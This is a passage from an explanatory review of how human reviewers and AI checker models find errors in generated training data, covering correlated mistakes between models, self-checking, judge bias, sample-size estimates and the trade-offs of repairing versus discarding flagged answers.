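Knowledge of the field matters most when different words mean the same thing. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) describes a case where GPT-5.4-mini checked a claim that antibiotics do little to shorten certain respiratory infections. The source text gave strong evidence of this for closely related conditions, including the common cold, but used different terms. The model treated the difference in terms as a difference in substance and marked the claim as unsupported. The researchers count this as an error, although the model agreed well with doctors overall. In data cleaning, the same error would lead a developer to discard a sound answer.

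A reviewer who doesn't know the subject adds much less. Trainee doctors interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a study of general practice in Germany, said they could spot a model's mistake only if they already knew enough about the subject.

People also decide what counts as an error. For *SafeMed-R1* (2026), a medical language model, 160 physicians reviewed question-answer pairs and scored each 1 or 0. A pair earned a 1 only if the answer was accurate, addressed the question directly and was complete enough for clinical use. Vague answers and badly posed questions got a 0 even if they contained nothing false. A model can apply such a rule, but the people responsible for the trained model have to choose it and write it clearly. *Thomson* (2026) warns that gaps in the guidelines lead experts to interpret the same instructions differently, and recommends screening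 a draft against a checklist before any expert works on it.

Third, people can notice faults that nobody thought to list. For *StethoLM* (2026), a model that analyses heart and lung sounds, a clinically trained author first read generated pairs freely to find recurring errors. The author then checked 70 random pairs against fixed error categories, such as answers that mention sounds missing from the original annotations.

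*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) shows how such a reading can change the rest of the review. A model judge decided whether generated text revealed a patient's sensitive diagnosis, and a person labelled 300 random texts without seeing its verdicts. The two agreed on 85%. The judge missed no diagnoses, but 19 of the 51 it reported were false alarms, including 15 that it had inferred from symptoms alone. The researchers then had a person read all 1,270 positive labels that rested only on symptoms. They also found that a software failure had duplicated records, which gave 29 patients wrong labels. A better judging prompt would not have fixed those errors.

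### Crowdworkers, experts and models

How well people check facts depends greatly on who they are. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) compared crowdworkers, experts and language models at deciding whether a text is consistent with its source. It measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Crowdworkers scored 0.07, even after the researchers had rejected about half of all submissions as careless or dishonest. GPT-4's answers to four differently worded prompts scored 0.71, although a model that agrees with itself may be repeating a mistake.

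The experts, two of the authors, labelled a harder set of texts on which the models had disagreed with the original labels. Their agreement, measured by kappa, rose from 0.49 when they worked separately to 0.85 after they discussed their differences. For 69% of the labels they changed, one expert had found an inconsistency that the other had missed. This is a reason to have two people read difficult items, even when both are qualified.

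Crowdworkers also did poorly in other studies. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reports a review of 108 passages that crowdworkers had marked as faulty, in which only 45.3% of the annotations were judged correct, about the same as for language models. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that models with fact-checking tools matched the reference labels for long factual answers more often than human annotators did. It also cites earlier evidence that an assertive tone affects how many errors people notice.

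Experts can also struggle if the task is hard enough. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in long, machine-written research reports on their own subjects. The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the rest, 120 with errors they had inserted and 23 that were sound. The specialists judged 60.8% of these claims correctly, so they must have missed at least 33 of the 120 false ones, even if they misjudged all 23 sound ones. Marking every hidden claim as unsupported would have scored 84%.

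The specialists did much better when they reviewed a model's verdicts and evidence instead of starting from nothing. Their accuracy rose to 80.4% after one round and to 90.9% after two more rounds with stronger models. The published percentages imply the following counts for the first round:

| Before the review | Claims | Specialist right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 64 |
| Only the model right | 40 | 32 |
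| Only the specialist right | 23 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

The specialists usually accepted good corrections and resisted bad ones, but they never corrected a claim that both had got wrong. Some of the gain may come from comparing two sets of evidence, whether a person or a model does it. When one model reviewed another's verdicts, the final verdicts were more accurate than the original ones.

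Huang and colleagues also tested SAFE, an automated checker that Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024. It splits an answer into claims and searches Google for evidence on each. On the specialist reports, SAFE labelled 55.9% of all claims correctly but only 40.6% of the supported ones, so using it as a filter would have discarded most of the supported claims. Huang and colleagues' own checker, which reads whole documents, reached 87.2% accuracy with GPT-5. However, experts had decided the reference labels partly by reviewing that checker's verdicts, which may have favoured it.

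### Evidence from medicine

Medical studies also give mixed results. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), six medical experts and a DeepSeek model judged whether exam answers were correct. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.649, which the researchers call substantial but not equivalent to expert judgement. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two less favourable studies. In one, ratings by more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of AI evaluators on the same cases. In the other, the best of five model judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. A developer who checks several qualities, such as accuracy and completeness, would therefore need to validate the model's judgement on each one.

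Models sometimes catch errors that clinicians miss. *Artificial Authority*, a review of model judges in healthcare, describes a GPT-4o judge that flagged an answer for including medicines that are not for asthma, an error that human reviewers had overlooked.

In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026) had six models write exam questions and then vote on which were valid. Physicians answered 90 of the approved questions and chose the designated answer 85.6% of the time. At least half of the models chose it on 94.4% of the questions, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the models, because the same six had written and approved the questions. If an approved answer was wrong, a physician who gave the right one would be marked wrong.

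### The cost of a careful human check

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, paid professional annotators to check 1,913 claims from model-written answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Three annotators judged each claim against web pages from a list of approved sites, at a total cost of about $7.50 per claim. The answers contained 11.3 claims on average, so checking a whole answer cost about $85. Nahum and colleagues spent about $1.43 per text on three crowdworkers and less than one cent on a single GPT-4 verdict. The $1.43 excludes the considerable time the researchers spent reviewing the crowdworkers' submissions.

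The labels Niwa and colleagues paid for were consistent. When two more people relabelled 50 of the claims, all three sets of labels agreed on 94%. GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5, given the text of the relevant page, matched the annotators' labels on about 74% of claims. The annotators had the easier task because they saw the short passage behind the original label, while the models had to find it in a longer text. Both models did worse on claims that directly answered the question (71% for GPT-5.1 and 67% for Sonnet 5) than on supplementary ones, which is worrying for question-answer data.

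Specialist work takes longer. Huang and colleagues needed more than 400 expert-hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim. Their checker cost $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1.

In the television-manual experiment, manual correction made practically no difference to the trained model's score, so spending this much on review does not guarantee a better model.

### Letting models choose what people read

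A developer can have experts review only the items where models find a problem. Nahum and colleagues had GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 relabel 160 texts from each of four human-labelled datasets. Experts then reviewed every text on which the models disagreed with the original label.

| Dataset | Models disagreed with the label | Experts found the label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% |
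| Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| Fact verification | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% |

Between 28% and 62% of the disagreements between the models and the original labels were real errors, depending on the dataset. The share rose with the models' confidence, to over two-thirds when they were more than 95% confident. The true error rates may be higher than those in the table, because the experts did not read texts where the models agreed with the original label.

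The researchers also tried using the models' verdicts on training data without human review. They fine-tuned small classifiers after either removing or reversing the labels that the models confidently rejected. Both methods improved performance, by up to 4%, while removing the same number of random examples did not, so the confident verdicts had some value even without review. But reversing a yes-or-no label is much simpler than rewriting an answer, so we can infer little from this result about how well models rewrite answers.

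*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar approach to medical risk scores, which doctors calculate from a patient's record. The benchmark's original labels relied on patient details that GPT-4 extracted. Ye and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro recompute each score five times with web search and a code tool, and kept a result only if at least four runs agreed. They estimate that at least 27% of the original test labels were wrong or impossible to compute.

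Physicians then worked out the scores for 50 of the cases where the old and new labels differed most. The new labels matched the physicians' scores in 74% of these cases and the old ones in 20%. These figures don't describe the whole benchmark.

Ye and colleagues also trained one model on the old labels and another on the new ones. The second was 13.5 percentage points more accurate on the cases the physicians had labelled. Because the old labels were especially poor on those cases, the gain on ordinary cases may be smaller. The physicians tested the relabelling method but did not correct the training labels, so the gain came from automated cleaning with outside tools. The researchers relied on the physicians' work to show that the new labels were better and to compare the trained models reliably.

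People can also judge how much an error matters. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), an automated grader marked 78 of a model's 1,664 answers as wrong. An oncologist read those 78 and decided which could affect a patient's care. The oncologist also read 38 cases in which the model had answered one version of a question correctly and another version incorrectly. But the oncologist would not have seen an error that the grader missed and the model repeated when the question was reworded.

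### Two benchmarks that people checked

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used this kind of selection to check WikiProfile, a benchmark they generated with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It covers about 2,200 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each. They flagged a fact for human review if four leading models all failed at least one of its questions. This flagged 237 facts (10.7%), and the reviewers removed 43 of them as poor.

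The other 194 were sound, so an automatic filter that deleted everything flagged would have removed more than four good facts for every bad one. Many of the good facts removed would have been among the hardest in the set.

The researchers also read 50 facts that three of the four models had got wrong and found three errors (6%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 16%), so the unanimous-failure rule missed some poor items. They did not report checking a sample of facts that most of the models answered correctly. Errors are probably rarer among those facts, but the two checks do not give an error rate for the whole benchmark.

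Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, had people check every item that survived automatic filtering for the closed-book part of a Google benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro first answered each question using web search, and the researchers kept only questions for which five other models failed to give the same answer without search. This filter selects hard questions, but it also selects questions that Gemini answered wrongly, because models that answer those correctly appear to fail. Careful human review is especially important after a filter like this.

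Three annotators independently checked each of the remaining pairs against the web and looked for a Wikipedia page that supported the answer. They could correct a simple fault, but another annotator then had to finalise the new version. They discarded any faulty pair they did not correct. For a separate set of questions that require web search, the researchers kept a pair only if all three annotators judged the answer correct, unique and unlikely to change within five years.

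WikiProfile and FACTS are test sets, and neither study measured what human review does for a model trained on the data. Test sets also justify more expensive review, because a wrong reference answer misgrades every model tested, while a model can often learn from training data with some errors. Developers who use the same selection methods on training data should still expect similar false alarms. If the difficult items are valuable, a person should read the flagged ones before anybody deletes them.

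### Estimating the error rate from a random sample

Items that a model flags are not typical of the dataset, so their error rate is a poor estimate of the error rate in the rest. A random sample avoids this problem. In *Synthetic data distillation enables the extraction of clinical information at scale*, before fine-tuning, researchers manually reviewed 1,000 random questions from their generated data to measure its accuracy and learn how the generator tended to fail.

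Suppose a reviewer reads 300 random items from a cleaned dataset and finds 15 errors. The estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 8%. The next table shows how the interval narrows with larger samples if 5% of the items sampled have errors. The costs are based on one claim per item and the $7.50 that Niwa and colleagues paid.

| Items read | Errors found | 95% interval | Cost |
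|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2.2% to 11.2% | $750 |
| 300 | 15 | 3.1% to 8.1% | $2,250 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.8% to 6.5% | $7,500 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 4.1% to 6.0% | $15,000 |

To plan a sample, a developer can use the approximation

n = 3.84 × p(1 − p) ÷ m²

where n is the number of items, p is the expected error rate and m is the margin of error. For an error rate of 5% and a margin of 2 points, n is about 456. Halving the margin requires four times as many items. The size of the dataset hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 300 items say as much about half a million pairs as about ten thousand.

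Small samples can make a dataset look better than it is. In *Medicines, Diseases, Indications, and Contraindications (MeDIC)*, a check of 100 random sections from US drug labels found that a model had extracted 96 satisfactorily. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate is 1.6% to 9.8%. Comparing two cleaning methods requires larger samples. A developer would need to read nearly 1,900 items from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in errors from 6% to 4%.

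A sample of 300 items is more useful for finding kinds of error. It has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects 1% of the items, but only a 26% chance if the fault affects 0.1%.

The developer can also have people review both the pairs that a checker model flags and a random sample of the rest. Suppose the checker flags 1,000 of 10,000 pairs, and people read all 1,000 and find 400 real errors. They then read 300 random pairs from the other 9,000 and find six errors, or 2%. That rate implies about 180 errors among the 9,000, although the 95% interval is wide, at roughly 80 to 390. The checker's estimated recall is 400/580, or 69%. Without the random sample, the developer would know how many flags were false alarms but not how many errors the checker had missed.

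These intervals account for chance in which items were sampled, but not for the reviewer's mistakes. If 5% of the items are wrong and the reviewer misses 30% of the errors, the measured rate will be about 3.5%, however large the sample. A developer can test for this, as Huang and colleagues did, by hiding items with known errors among those the reviewer reads.

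## Whether the checker makes the same mistakes as the generator

A checker catches fewer of a generator's errors when it makes the same mistakes. Suppose a generator writes 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and the checker makes the same mistake on 8 of those 10. It can then catch at most 2 errors. Even if it catches both and flags no correct answers, 8 of the remaining 98 answers are wrong, so the error rate falls only from 10% to 8.2%. If the checker's mistakes are instead unrelated to the generator's, and it misses a fifth of all errors at random, it catches about 8 of the 10 and the error rate falls to about 2.2%.

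The difference grows when a developer adds a second check. A second independent checker that also misses a fifth of errors would leave, on average, 0.4 of the original 10 errors, while a second checker with the same false beliefs as the first would leave all 8 that the first one missed.

Developers who expect a stronger model to replace a human reviewer assume that it will make few of the same mistakes as the generator. Others, who hold that checking must add information, expect the two models to share many mistakes, at least about facts.

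### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used models' published answers to multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models make the same mistake. In one set, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

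These figures cover only questions that both models get wrong, so a checker would miss a smaller share of the generator's errors than they suggest. Suppose a generator makes 100 errors, and the checker would also get 50 of those questions wrong. If the two models give the same wrong answer to 60% of the 50, they share 30 wrong answers and differ on the other 20. The checker can then spot up to 70 errors, and the developer can discard those items. But if the checker corrects them from memory instead, it can fix only 50, and it replaces the other 20 wrong answers with different wrong answers.

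Multiple-choice tests may also exaggerate the overlap between models' mistakes. They offer only a few wrong answers, and test writers choose tempting ones. Two models writing free text have more ways to make different mistakes.

Choosing a checker from another company reduces the overlap, but not by much. In the question set with mostly ten answer options, sharing a developer raised agreement on errors by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. In the four-option set, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. Models from different companies can also give the same wrong answers. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra-X-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them.

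In the four-option set, the models' accuracy mattered more than their developer. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13.5 points more often than two average models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

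Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. For example, two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 65.3% of them by chance, almost entirely because both are right. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or 0.42. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also reflects how confident the models are.

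The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably does not explain the trend. Faulty reference answers could explain some of it. When a benchmark's answer is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing an error, and such cases make up a larger share of a good model's apparent mistakes.

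Better models can leave fewer errors in the data even as the overlap between the generator's and the checker's mistakes grows. If a generator's error rate falls from 20% to 5% while the share of its errors that the checker also makes rises from 40% to 70%, the errors the checker can't catch fall from 8% of answers to 3.5%. The data improves, but checking contributes less to the improvement.

Models still share mistakes in newer tests. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If their errors were independent, fifteen models that were each right 75% of the time would score about 98% by majority vote. A developer who has several models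 vote on each training answer is therefore likely to keep many of the errors that most of the models share.

### Self-checking, same-family checking and cross-family checking

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct comparison of checkers. It tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 series. Sixteen were base models, which have learned only to continue text, and 21 had further training to follow instructions or reason at length. Each checker received a question and an answer, with no reference answer or document, and wrote out its reasoning before judging the answer correct or incorrect.

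To score a pairing, the researchers used verifier gain:

verifier gain = accuracy of the answers the checker accepts − accuracy of all the generator's answers

Suppose a generator answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and a checker accepts 63 of the right answers and 12 of the 30 wrong ones. Checking then raises the share of correct answers from 70% to 84%. A checker closely related to the generator might accept the same 63 right answers but 21 of the wrong ones, which would raise the share only to 75%.

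Verifier gain pools all questions, unlike Song and colleagues' generation-verification gap, so it equals the increase in a dataset's accuracy from filtering. Lu and colleagues designed it for another use, in which a model keeps answering a question until the checker accepts an answer. They tested this with 144 pairings of small models and up to ten attempts per question, and verifier gain predicted the actual improvement well.

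A checker's overall accuracy doesn't measure how well it catches the generator's mistakes. If 95% of the generated answers are right, a checker that accepts every answer is 95% accurate but removes none of the wrong ones.

Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers, somewhat larger when they checked answers from other models in their family, and largest when they checked answers from other families. More accurate models did not gain more from checking themselves. They also accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from their own family, including their own, but a slightly smaller share of those from other families.

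Training a model to reason had a similar effect. It raised the Qwen3 models' accuracy by 35.4 percentage points, but the models also accepted more of their own wrong answers. They gained less from checking their own answers and substantially more from checking answers from other model families.

The researchers also measured similarity directly by converting the written solutions from 12 of the models into numerical vectors and calculating how close each pair of models was on average. Checkers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own, whether or not the two models belonged to the same family. When the checker and generator came from different families, the gain from checking fell as their similarity rose. The gains within families were too small to show a clear relationship.

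A second measure of similarity was the probability that a checker assigned to the other model's text, which is what perplexity expresses. Checkers passed wrong answers more often when they assigned the text a higher probability. A developer may want to select training data with familiar wording if it helps a model learn, but a checker that also assigns that wording a high probability will pass more of the errors in it.

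### Facts and reasoning

The gains depended on the task as well as on the pairing.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Gain from checking |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K and AIME | Mathematical reasoning | Higher |
| Sudoku and 3SAT | Logical reasoning | Higher |
| Matrix multiplication | Exact calculation | Lower |
| CSQA | Common sense and knowledge of the world | Lower |
| MMLU (social sciences) | Knowledge of a field | Lower |
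| MMLU (science and engineering) and GPQA | Specialised scientific knowledge | Lower |

In 3SAT, the task is to choose true or false for several variables so that a logical formula holds. As in sudoku, a solution is much easier to check than to find. The obvious way to check a matrix product, however, is to calculate it again. Questions about facts are also no easier to check than to answer, which fits the near-zero gaps that Song and colleagues measured on trivia.

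For factual question-answer data, a checker from a different model family than the generator is better than one from the same family, but the advantage may be modest. All nine tasks were closed-book, so the study does not show how much model family matters when the checker can read a manual or a web page.

### Other reasons why self-checking adds little

Besides shared beliefs, long reasoning could explain why the gains from self-checking are small. A model that reasons at length may already check its answer while writing it, which leaves few detectable errors for a separate check to find. Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong". At least one appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the families that gained more from checking themselves. The search is crude because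 it counts every use of "wait" or "mistake" as a sign of checking. But if this explanation is right, a developer whose generator already reasons at length should not expect much from having it check its answers again.

The difficulty of the errors probably matters too. When a strong model checks its own work, the only mistakes to find are on questions that a strong model got wrong. Its cross-family score is an average over many generators, including very small ones whose mistakes are easier to spot. These weaker generators also leave more room for improvement. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of model family and generator strength. A cleaner test would give one generator's answers to two equally accurate checkers, one from the generator's own family and one from outside it.

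The family labels could bias the results in the other direction. The study counts Qwen and DeepSeek as different families, but all four DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its larger R1 model. It also counts a base model and its instruction-trained version as different families. Some of the cross-family pairs are therefore closely related models, so the averages may understate the advantage of using an unrelated checker.

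### Judges that prefer answers like their own

In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues reported that language models used as judges favour their own output. Many researchers responded by choosing a judge from outside the set of models they were comparing. Goel and colleagues tested whether this was enough. They had 39 models answer 8,707 difficult questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without being given the correct answers.

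All nine judge models accepted more answers from models similar to themselves. The correlation between a model's score and its similarity to the judge averaged 0.84. Part of this correlation was legitimate, since a capable judge resembles other capable models, whose answers are better. But the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. It was 0.65 with Llama-3.1-8B as judge and 0.45 with Llama-3.1-70B, so the larger Llama was still biased, though less so.

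In one case, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the free-text answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%. If Qwen2.5-7B was no more accurate in free text, Qwen2.5-72B accepted at least half of the smaller model's wrong answers.

Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used one model's answers as the answer key for marking other models. The scores were too high for models less accurate than the one that supplied the key, particularly those from the same company, because the key marked shared errors as correct. The scores were too low for more accurate models, because the key marked their correct answers wrong wherever it contained an error. A developer who uses a weaker closed-book checker on a stronger generator's data can therefore expect it to discard many correct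 answers, often the ones the checker would have learned most from.

The similarity between two models can also affect how much one gains from training on the other's labels. Goel and colleagues had models with 1 to 3 billion parameters label data for 15 language tasks, then trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on the labels. On average, the larger models became 7.4 percentage points more accurate. They gained more on tasks where they and the labelling model made different mistakes. This relationship was much weaker, but still present, after the researchers adjusted for the difference in accuracy between the two models. The experiment involved labelling rather than cleaning, but the results fit the idea that a second model is most useful when it knows different things from the first.

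### Using the same model with different evidence

A model may still be able to clean its own data, because its mistakes depend partly on what it is reading and what it has to do. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent account of how a model can find its own errors. It uses the same model as generator and checker on long office tasks, such as writing a report from a folder of files.

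The model attempts each task ten times. One copy then searches the files for evidence to settle the points on which the attempts differ. A second copy, which can't see the first one's notes, tries to refute the points on which all ten agree. A third copy weighs both sets of findings, picks the best attempt and revises it.

In the paper's example, the task asks for a company's revenue. Two attempts give 100 million from a draft report, and a third gives 120 million from the final report. All three state the amount in dollars. The first copy looks up the version history and finds that the final report replaced the draft. The second looks up the currency and finds that the amount should be in euros. A majority vote would have chosen 100 million dollars, which has both the wrong figure and the wrong currency.

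The table shows average scores on five sets of tasks.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote over ten attempts | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Same model picks an attempt, with access to the files | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| Full method, picking an attempt only | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| Full method, with revision | 53.4 | 56.1 |

Voting added almost nothing. Access to the files produced about half of the improvement available from picking a better attempt, and the rest came from dividing the work into narrower tasks and giving the model a library of written checking instructions. One instruction is to look for relevant documents that no attempt had opened. The generator could open the same files, but a checker given one disputed figure has something specific to look for.

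Errors shared by all ten attempts were much harder to find. On one set of tasks, 34% of the points on which all of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts agreed were wrong, counting points that all of them left out. In about 70% of the shared errors that the checker missed, it had confirmed a correct intermediate result, but the mistake came in a later step. Picking an attempt with the full method raised the score by only 0.6 points on tasks where all ten attempts gave the same answer, compared with 6.1 points where the answers differed.

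Zhang and colleagues did not clean question-answer data or train a model on the results, and ten attempts per item would take a lot of compute for a large dataset. But the same idea suggests a procedure for grounded answers that uses less compute. A developer can ask the generator to find the sentence in the manual that supports one claim, such as how long the television waits before turning itself off, instead of asking whether the whole answer is good.

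### What went wrong when Llama cleaned its own family's data

An obvious explanation for why Llama's cleaning worked poorly in the television-manual experiment is that the cleaner made the same mistakes as the generator. The Llama judges that Goel and colleagues tested were lenient towards similar models, so the cleaner could easily have labelled some of the generator's hallucinations "good".

However, missed errors would better explain why cleaning didn't help than why it did harm. In the study by Lu and colleagues, Llama 3 models gained a little even from checking their own work. The television answers were also grounded in the manual, so the cleaner could read the relevant section and had less need to rely on what it had learned about televisions. It may still have shared the generator's tendencies, such as filling a gap in the manual with a plausible menu step.

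If the harm was real, one possible reason is that Llama followed the cleaning instructions poorly. It may have marked sound answers as incomplete and sent them for rewriting. Lewis and colleagues describe the cleaning prompts as instructions for GPT-4o, and wording that suits one model may work badly with another. Llama may also have inserted comments about its edits into the rewritten answers, and the trained model would then have learned to write similar comments. Or Llama may have labelled the answers well but rewritten them badly.

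Lewis and colleagues call the Llama cleaning "largely unsuccessful", but they judge it by the trained model's score and report no count of the cleaner's own mistakes. Each explanation predicts a different pattern in the cleaned data:

| Explanation | What a reader of the data would find |
|---|---|
| Shared errors | Llama labelled faulty answers "good", and the human reviewer corrected them |
| Weak instruction-following | Llama flagged many sound answers, or its rewrites contain stray remarks |
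| Poor rewriting | Llama flagged the right answers, but its new versions contain unsupported claims |

More than one of these could be true. The researchers said they would publish the cleaned data, which would let others compare Llama's version of the 534 answers with the hand-corrected one.

GPT-4o was both more capable than Llama-3-70B and from a different developer, so its better result does not settle the question either. A researcher could separate the two explanations by adding a cleaner from a third developer that is about as capable as Llama-3-70B, or by having Llama clean answers written by GPT-4o. In the second test, if shared errors were the main problem, Llama should catch a larger share of GPT-4o's mistakes than of its own family's, provided the mistakes are equally hard to spot. If Llama was bad at labelling or rewriting, it should do about as badly on both.

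The original study includes half of such a comparison. GPT-4o cleaned both its own question-answer pairs and Llama's, and the models trained on the two sets had similar scores, so self-cleaning did no obvious damage in that case. But GPT-4o may have written better pairs to begin with, which could have hidden a disadvantage from checking its own work.

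## Whether errors are found reliably and whether rewriting adds new ones

A model that cleans a dataset can make it worse, even if it shares none of the generator's mistakes, by flagging too many good answers and rewriting some of them badly. A developer can predict whether this will happen by estimating five quantities from a small hand-checked sample.

### When repair lowers the error rate

The five quantities are:

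- e, the share of generated answers that are wrong
- r, the share of wrong answers that the checker flags (its recall)
- s, the share of flagged wrong answers that the rewrite fixes
- f, the share of correct answers that the checker flags (its false-alarm rate)
- d, the chance that rewriting a correct answer makes it wrong

Repair removes a share e·r·s of errors and adds a share (1 − e)·f·d, so

error rate after repair = e − e·r·s + (1 − e)·f·d.

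The error rate falls only if e·r·s is larger than (1 − e)·f·d.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of answers are wrong (e = 0.10). The checker flags 50% of the wrong answers (r = 0.5) and 15% of the correct ones (f = 0.15). Rewriting fixes 60% of the wrong answers it is given (s = 0.6) and spoils 30% of the correct ones (d = 0.3). Out of 1,000 answers, the checker flags 50 of the 100 wrong ones and 135 of the 900 correct ones. Rewriting fixes 30 answers and spoils about 40, so the error rate rises from 10% to about 11%. If the developer discards the 185 flagged answers instead, 815 remain and 50 of them are wrong, an error rate of about 6.1%.

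The same cleaner can improve one dataset and damage another, depending on how many answers are wrong to begin with. With these values of r, s, f and d, repair leaves the error rate unchanged when about 13% of the answers are wrong. It would lower an error rate of 20% to 17.6% but raise one of 5% to 7.8%, because a dataset with fewer errors has more correct answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix.

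Discarding lowers the error rate whenever r is greater than f, a much easier condition to meet. In the illustration, discarding would give cleaner data than repair even if rewriting never spoiled a correct answer. Repair would then leave 7% of the answers wrong, since 20 of the flagged errors would survive the rewrite, but it would keep all 1,000 questions.

### How many errors checkers find

*GENAUDIT* (Krishna, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) reports an early measurement of r and f. It describes a tool that compares a summary with its source document and suggests corrections. The tool used Flan-UL2, an open Google model that the researchers fine-tuned on human corrections of Wikipedia summaries. Annotators reviewed the tool's suggestions on summaries from eight language models and marked any errors it had missed. About 4% of the words in the summaries were wrong.

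| Checker | Wrong words found (recall) | Precision | Words added by its edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Flan-UL2 | 40.4% | 95.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4, prompted with four examples | 40.7% | 28.5% | 8.8% |

GPT-4 found about as many errors as the much smaller model, but most of the words it changed had been correct. According to these figures, it changed only about 4% of the correct words. Because correct words outnumbered wrong ones by 24 to 1, these mistaken changes still outnumbered the errors it found.

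The comparison may be unfair to GPT-4. The annotators had reviewed the fine-tuned model's suggestions, so an error that GPT-4 noticed and the fine-tuned model missed counted as a false alarm unless the annotators had found it themselves. On a separate test with Wikipedia summaries, GPT-4's precision was 63.9%, still below the fine-tuned model's 87.4%.

Current models find many more errors. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with five "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict instead of text. One test used 2,675 answers, summaries and data descriptions that six language models had written from supplied sources. Human annotators had marked the unsupported content.

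GPT-6 Sol and a decision model called Perplexity Decider had the same balanced accuracy, 82.7%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty responses a checker flags and the share of sound ones it accepts. GPT-6 Sol missed fewer faulty responses than Perplexity Decider (5.9% versus 31.5%) but flagged more sound ones (28.8% versus 3.2%). Another decision model, jev, fell between them.

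The next table applies these rates to a dataset where 10% of answers are wrong. The repair column assumes, as in the illustration, that rewriting fixes 60% of flagged errors and introduces errors into 30% of the correct answers that were flagged.

| Checker | r | f | Error rate after discarding | Data kept | Error rate after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 94.1% | 28.8% | 0.9% | 65% | 12.1% |
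| jev | 79.4% | 14.4% | 2.6% | 79% | 9.1% |
| Perplexity Decider | 68.5% | 3.2% | 3.5% | 90% | 6.8% |

GPT-6 Sol would be the best of the three for discarding and the worst for repair. It wrongly flags many good answers, which a developer with plenty of data could afford to discard. Rewriting every flagged answer would be acceptable only if the rewriter rarely spoils good text. The decision models cannot rewrite answers, so another model would have to do the repair.

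These detection rates come from one dataset in which 35% of the responses were faulty, and they may differ on other data. Liu and colleagues had GPT-6 Sol give its verdict without an explanation, and it might raise fewer false alarms if it reasoned first. Running GPT-6 Sol on the whole test cost about $11, compared with 9 cents for Perplexity Decider.

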